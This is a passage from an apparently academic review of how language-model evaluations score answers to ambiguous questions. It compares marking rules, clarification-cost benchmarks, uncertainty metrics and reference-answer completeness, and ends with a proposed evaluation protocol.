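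The threshold also depends on limiting each case to three readings. A model that misses one of three readings scores at most 67% and fails, but a model that misses one of five can still score 80% and pass. An evaluation with longer lists of readings would do better to set a minimum score for each reading.

By this standard, Gemini 3 Pro passed 47.3% of the AmbigQA questions, and the five models averaged 35.1%. Staliūnaitė and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller and older model, answered 60.2% of the ambiguous AmbigQA questions correctly under the lenient rule. The scoring rules, judges and selection of questions all differed, so these figures do not show that Llama is the better model.

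Path consistency has a drawback of its own, which is that it usually gives every reading equal weight. Ziletti and D'Ambrosi point out that their strict test requires correct answers even for less natural readings. This is a reasonable test of what a model can do, but not of how often it serves its users. For the latter, an evaluator would weight each reading by the share of people who mean it:

$$\text{score}(x) = \sum_i P(i \mid x)\, a_i$$

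Here $a_i$ is the model's accuracy when the user means reading $i$. If 80% of people mean the 2016 film, the model that always says Johansson scores 80% and the guesser still scores 50%. Both the weighted and unweighted scores are worth reporting, because a high weighted score can hide a reading the model always gets wrong.

### What is a question to the user worth?

Evaluations usually score clarifying questions by treating each one as a prediction that the request is unclear. *Precision* is the share of the model's questions that were needed, and *recall* is the share of unclear requests on which it asked. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) uses both. Recall alone is not much use, because a model can get perfect recall by asking every time.

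In *iPrefBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a phone, between 60% and 77% of the agents' questions were necessary. Adding a separate clarification phase raised recall and the share of tasks completed, but lowered precision. Another useful measure, from *When and What to Ask* (2026), is the number of conversations in which the model keeps asking after it has everything it needs.

These measures do not put a price on the user's trouble. Ta, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *One More Turn, Less Regret*, do. In their benchmark, RegretBench, a simulated user has one hidden reading in mind, and the model can ask questions before it answers. The reward for a conversation is

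$$R = U - C - P$$

where $U$ is 1 if the model ends up with the right reading and 0 otherwise, $C$ is the cost of the conversation, and $P$ is a penalty for questions that are useless or redundant. The *regret* is the difference between this reward and that of a reference planner, which works from the benchmark's own list of readings and useful questions.

A simplified version of the score gives credit for the right final answer and subtracts a fixed 0.2 for each clarifying question. Suppose users mean each film equally often and answer honestly when the model asks which one they mean.

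| Model | Answers at once | Asks first |
|---|---|---|
| Right actor for each film | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Always Johansson | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Swaps the actors | 0.5 | −0.2 |
| Guesses | 0.5 | 0.3 |

Asking which film the user means helps only the model that can use the reply. It makes the swapper less accurate, because the swapper is right half the time by chance until the user names the film. A rule that gives credit just for asking would reward all four models equally.

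For a model that can answer every reading, the gain from one decisive question is

$$1 - \max_y p^*(y \mid x)$$

which is the chance that the most common answer would have been wrong. It is 0.5 when people mean each film equally often, 0.1 when 90% of them mean the 2016 film, and 0 for the question about Kaa. The model should ask only if the price is lower than the gain.

RegretBench cannot test much of this range. Ta and colleagues kept only questions where clarification would change the answer and no reading dominates, and their simulated users mean each reading equally often. A first clarifying question is therefore nearly always worthwhile, so the benchmark mainly tests whether the model asks a good one and then stops. It also penalizes the model for the length of its messages but not for the user's effort in replying.

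The number of clarifying questions allowed also affects scores. In *Clarify-Then-Search* (2026), a benchmark for systems that can clarify a request before a long web search, a GPT model did best with one or two questions, but Baidu's ERNIE did best with three. A ranking based on one limit, or one penalty per question, may not hold at another.

### What the summary metrics reward

Once an evaluator has marked the answers, a summary metric measures how well an uncertainty score agrees with the marks. Kang and colleagues describe this as the standard approach and argue that it tests epistemic uncertainty, because correctness reflects what a model can produce. That is true only if the marks depend on the model. If every direct answer to a vague question counts as wrong, the marks mostly depend on the question rather than the model.

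AUROC gives every pair of a right and a wrong answer the same weight. The prediction rejection ratio instead scores an uncertainty measure by how much the accuracy of the remaining answers improves as the most uncertain ones are rejected, with 0 for random rejection and 1 for perfect rejection. The ratio therefore depends on how many answers are rejected. Goloburda and colleagues stopped after rejecting 75% of the answers, whereas some earlier work stopped at 50%. Suppose two of ten answers are wrong. The first measure ranks them as the most and the least uncertain, while the second ranks them fifth and sixth. Both measures have an AUROC of 0.5. If the evaluator averages the accuracy at each step and stops at 50%, the first measure's ratio is 0.29 and the second's is −0.33. If the evaluator stops at 70%, the ratios are 0.06 and 0.08. A low limit hides a serious fault in the first measure,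 which is most confident in a wrong answer.

The concordance score that Tomov and colleagues used rewards a measure for ranking questions by how far the model's answer distribution is from the true one, without marking any answer right or wrong. It rewards a measure for giving a high score to the model that only ever names Elsa, whereas AUROC with lenient marking would penalise this.

All three metrics depend only on the order of the confidence scores. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out that a model could inflate all its confidence scores equally without changing its AUROC. They want every benchmark to report calibration as well. They found no calibration results in the public reports on nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

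Measuring calibration doesn't avoid the problem of how to mark answers to ambiguous questions, because it uses the same marks. One common measure is the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between confidence and correctness, for which lower is better. Suppose we measure a model's confidence by how much its answers to the vague question agree. The model that always answers Johansson has a confidence of 1, and the model that names each actor half the time has a confidence of 0.5. With lenient marking, their Brier scores are 0 and 0.25, so the first model looks better. With path consistency, the scores are 0.5 and 0.25, so the second looks better.

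### When the marking decides which measure wins

The worked example also shows how the choice of rule affects a comparison between uncertainty measures. If we treat each of the four models' answers about the actor as one case and mark it by path consistency with the 0.8 threshold, the first case passes and the other three fail (assuming the guesser isn't lucky). Answer entropy then has an AUROC of 0.33, and the instability score, which is above zero only for the guesser, has an AUROC of 0.67.

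Adding the four correct answers about Kaa raises the AUROC for entropy to 0.73 and leaves instability at 0.67, so entropy does better, although only the mix of questions has changed. If the evaluator instead counts every direct answer about the actor as wrong, entropy's lead grows, at 0.875 to 0.625. With lenient marking there are no errors to detect, so the AUROC is undefined.

Something similar may have happened with CLUES. Instability beat answer entropy under the strict rule but not in the deployment test, though the two evaluations differed in more than the marking rule.

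Even when the scoring rule is fixed, the result depends on who or what applies it. Staliūnaitė and colleagues used two models to mark the same Qwen3-14B answers to AmbigQA. A language model accepted 52.6% of them, and AlignScore, a model trained to check factual consistency, accepted 33.2%. In one case, the reference answer was "2001 fiscal year", and the language model accepted "2001" but AlignScore did not.

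*Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) compared eight uncertainty measures on four datasets with four models, and found that changing only the method for marking answers changed the ranking of the measures. A major cause was answer length. Some marking methods count the words that an answer shares with the reference and penalise extra words, so they tend to mark long answers wrong. Long answers also have a low sequence probability, so a measure based on sequence probability appears to detect errors when it is partly detecting length. Language models used as judges had the least length bias and agreed best with people on a sample of 450 answers.

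Researchers who are free to choose a marking method can also easily make a favoured measure look better than it is. In *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) deliberately chose the most favourable method for each measure. The probability of an answer's least likely token then ranked among the top three measures in 50% of cases, up from 12.5%. Answer length, which is not a serious measure of uncertainty, rose from 31% to 56%.

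Random marking errors are less harmful because they pull every measure towards 0.5. If each mark is wrong with probability $p$, Ielanskyi and colleagues give

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{noisy}} = \text{AUROC}\,(1-2p) + p$$

so a true value of 0.80 becomes 0.74 when 10% of the marks are wrong. But this is exact only if right and wrong answers are equally common. If just 5% of the answers are wrong, the same 10% of bad marks reduces 0.80 to about 0.59, because about two-thirds of the answers marked wrong are in fact right. In the CLUES deployment test only 4.4% of answers were wrong, so a small number of marking errors could have blurred the comparison.

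Ielanskyi and colleagues recommend calculating the AUROC separately for each of several judge models and averaging the results. The standard deviation of the estimate can reach 0.04 with one judge, and using four judges cuts it by about half.

More judges won't help if they all work from the same incomplete list of answers. Suppose the reference lists only Johansson as the snake's voice. If a model knows both films and names each actor half the time, its entropy will be high and the judges will mark half its answers wrong. High entropy will then seem to have detected errors, even though those answers were correct. Santilli and colleagues warn about this kind of shared bias, which here would favour the measures that suffer from false doubt.

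### How complete are the reference answers?

AmbigQA's lists of readings are probably the best known, and Min and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to know whether one has found every reading. They paid workers to search Wikipedia for all the plausible answers to 14,042 questions that people had asked Google. For the evaluation questions, two workers did this independently and a third checked the results. On the development set, the first two had an F1 score of only 60.8 against each other, and the third made changes on 24% of the questions. Min and colleagues examined 50 questions and found that the reference was wrong for 4% of them.

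One worker labeled each of the 10,036 training questions, and nobody checked the labels. Workers found several answers for 47% of these questions, compared with 51% and 56% in the two evaluation sets. Min and colleagues suspect that workers missed some readings because they worked alone. Missed readings would affect methods that learn from these labels, such as the ambiguity classifier of Staliūnaitė and colleagues.

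Some of the odd readings come from the workers' instructions. For questions such as "When does the new Family Guy season come out?", workers could list up to three of the latest events before 2018. This probably explains the three answers about iPhone software that Tang and colleagues objected to. It also means a model gets no credit for giving the date of this year's season.

Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle (2026), in *Who is the richest club in the championship?*, used only a few AmbigQA examples, which they had checked themselves. Their reasons were that AmbigQA's workers disagreed about how unclear a question must be to count as ambiguous, and that searching Wikipedia for every answer sets a very low threshold for ambiguity.

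If the list omits a valid reading, each marking rule is affected differently. The lenient rule marks a correct answer to the missing reading as wrong. A test of path consistency doesn't cover that reading, so a collapse goes unnoticed. The distance rule penalises the model for giving a valid answer, and the rule for asking counts a sensible clarifying question as unnecessary.

TriviaQA has the opposite problem. Researchers use it as a set of clear questions, but at least one is ambiguous. It asks who wrote the music known as "The Wedding March" or "Here Comes The Bride", which are different pieces, by Mendelssohn and Wagner respectively. The reference answer is Mendelssohn, so Gemini 2.5 Flash got no credit for answering Wagner.

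Huang and colleagues used Qwen3-4B to estimate how common underspecified questions are. It classified 15.9% of a sample from TriviaQA as underspecified, and 53.4% of FRAMES, a set of harder questions that combine several facts. But it was right on only 71% of the labelled questions in one test set and 77% in a smaller, expert-checked set. If it wrongly flagged 23% of clear questions, it would flag more than 15.9% of a dataset with no ambiguity. Its error rate on clear TriviaQA questions must therefore be below 23%, but the true share of underspecified questions could be well above or below 16%.

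Huang and colleagues also had a model rewrite the underspecified questions to fit the reference answers. They scored answers by the words they shared with the reference. GPT-4o's score rose from 37.0% to 57.3% on Natural Questions and from 75.8% to 83.6% on TriviaQA. Gemini 2.5 Flash's score rose from 38.8% to 50.0% on Natural Questions but fell slightly on TriviaQA, from 76.0% to 74.4%. Because the rewriting model could see the reference answers, they treat the gains as an upper limit. They found little overlap in wording between the new questions and the answers, though a rewrite can reveal an answer without using any of its words.

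### Separating missed readings from wrong answers

Path consistency alone does not show whether a model can answer a question under a reading it never mentions. An evaluator has to ask the same question both with and without the readings stated. Two counts then distinguish the four models from one another and from a fifth that answers "Johansson" until someone mentions the 1967 film.

| Model | Readings missed when withheld | Wrong answers when stated |
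|---|---|---|
| Right actor for each film | 0 of 2 | 0% |
| Johansson unless told it is the 1967 film | 1 of 2 | 0% |
| Always Johansson | 1 of 2 | 50% |
| Swaps the actors | 0 of 2 | 100% |
| Guesses | 0 of 2 | 50% |

The second row shows a collapse of readings, and the third shows a collapse of answers. A model that wrongly names Sebastian Cabot for the 1967 film would produce the same counts as the third row, so the evaluator should also record whether each wrong answer is correct for another reading. A response that covers both films counts as addressing both readings.

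### A protocol

Researchers already use some of the methods in the steps below. The others follow from the arguments above, but nobody has tested them as a whole.

1. **Check the readings by hand.** Use questions with a short, complete list of readings, have at least two people check the list, and give the date for which the answers are correct. Human checking is established practice, as in AmbigQA and Tang and colleagues' smaller set. *Diversity is Not Ambiguity* (2026) also leaves questions without a finite list of answers out of its scoring of responses. The date is an inference from the outdated answers in AmbigQA.
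2. **Run both conditions.** State the readings in one and withhold them in the other, with the same questions, models, settings and judges. Researchers have used each condition, but the need to hold everything else constant is an inference from the CLUES tests, where several things changed at once.
3. **Include shared answers.** For every few questions like the one about the actor, add one like the question about Kaa, along with some that have only one reading. Clear questions are an established control. Shared-answer controls are an inference, and without them a model that asks about every unspecified detail can look careful.
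4. **Count missed readings and wrong answers separately.** Mark stated readings by path consistency, which is established, and report the accuracy for each reading as well as any pass rate. Keeping a separate count of missed readings is an inference from the worked example.
5. **Use several judges.** Average the results over them and compare a sample of their marks with human ones. Ielanskyi and colleagues and Santilli and colleagues both provide evidence for this, although it is not yet routine.
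6. **Report results by level of ambiguity.** Tomov and colleagues and Staliūnaitė and colleagues already do so. Give the proportion of each kind of question too, since a change in the mix can reverse a ranking. That last part is an inference.
7. **Charge for unnecessary questions.** RegretBench provides a precedent for subtracting a cost from the reward. Charging for the user's reply, as well as for the model's words, is an inference. So is reporting the results at several prices, such as 0.05, 0.2 and 0.5, because a doctor checking a dose will put up with more questions than someone settling a bet about a film.
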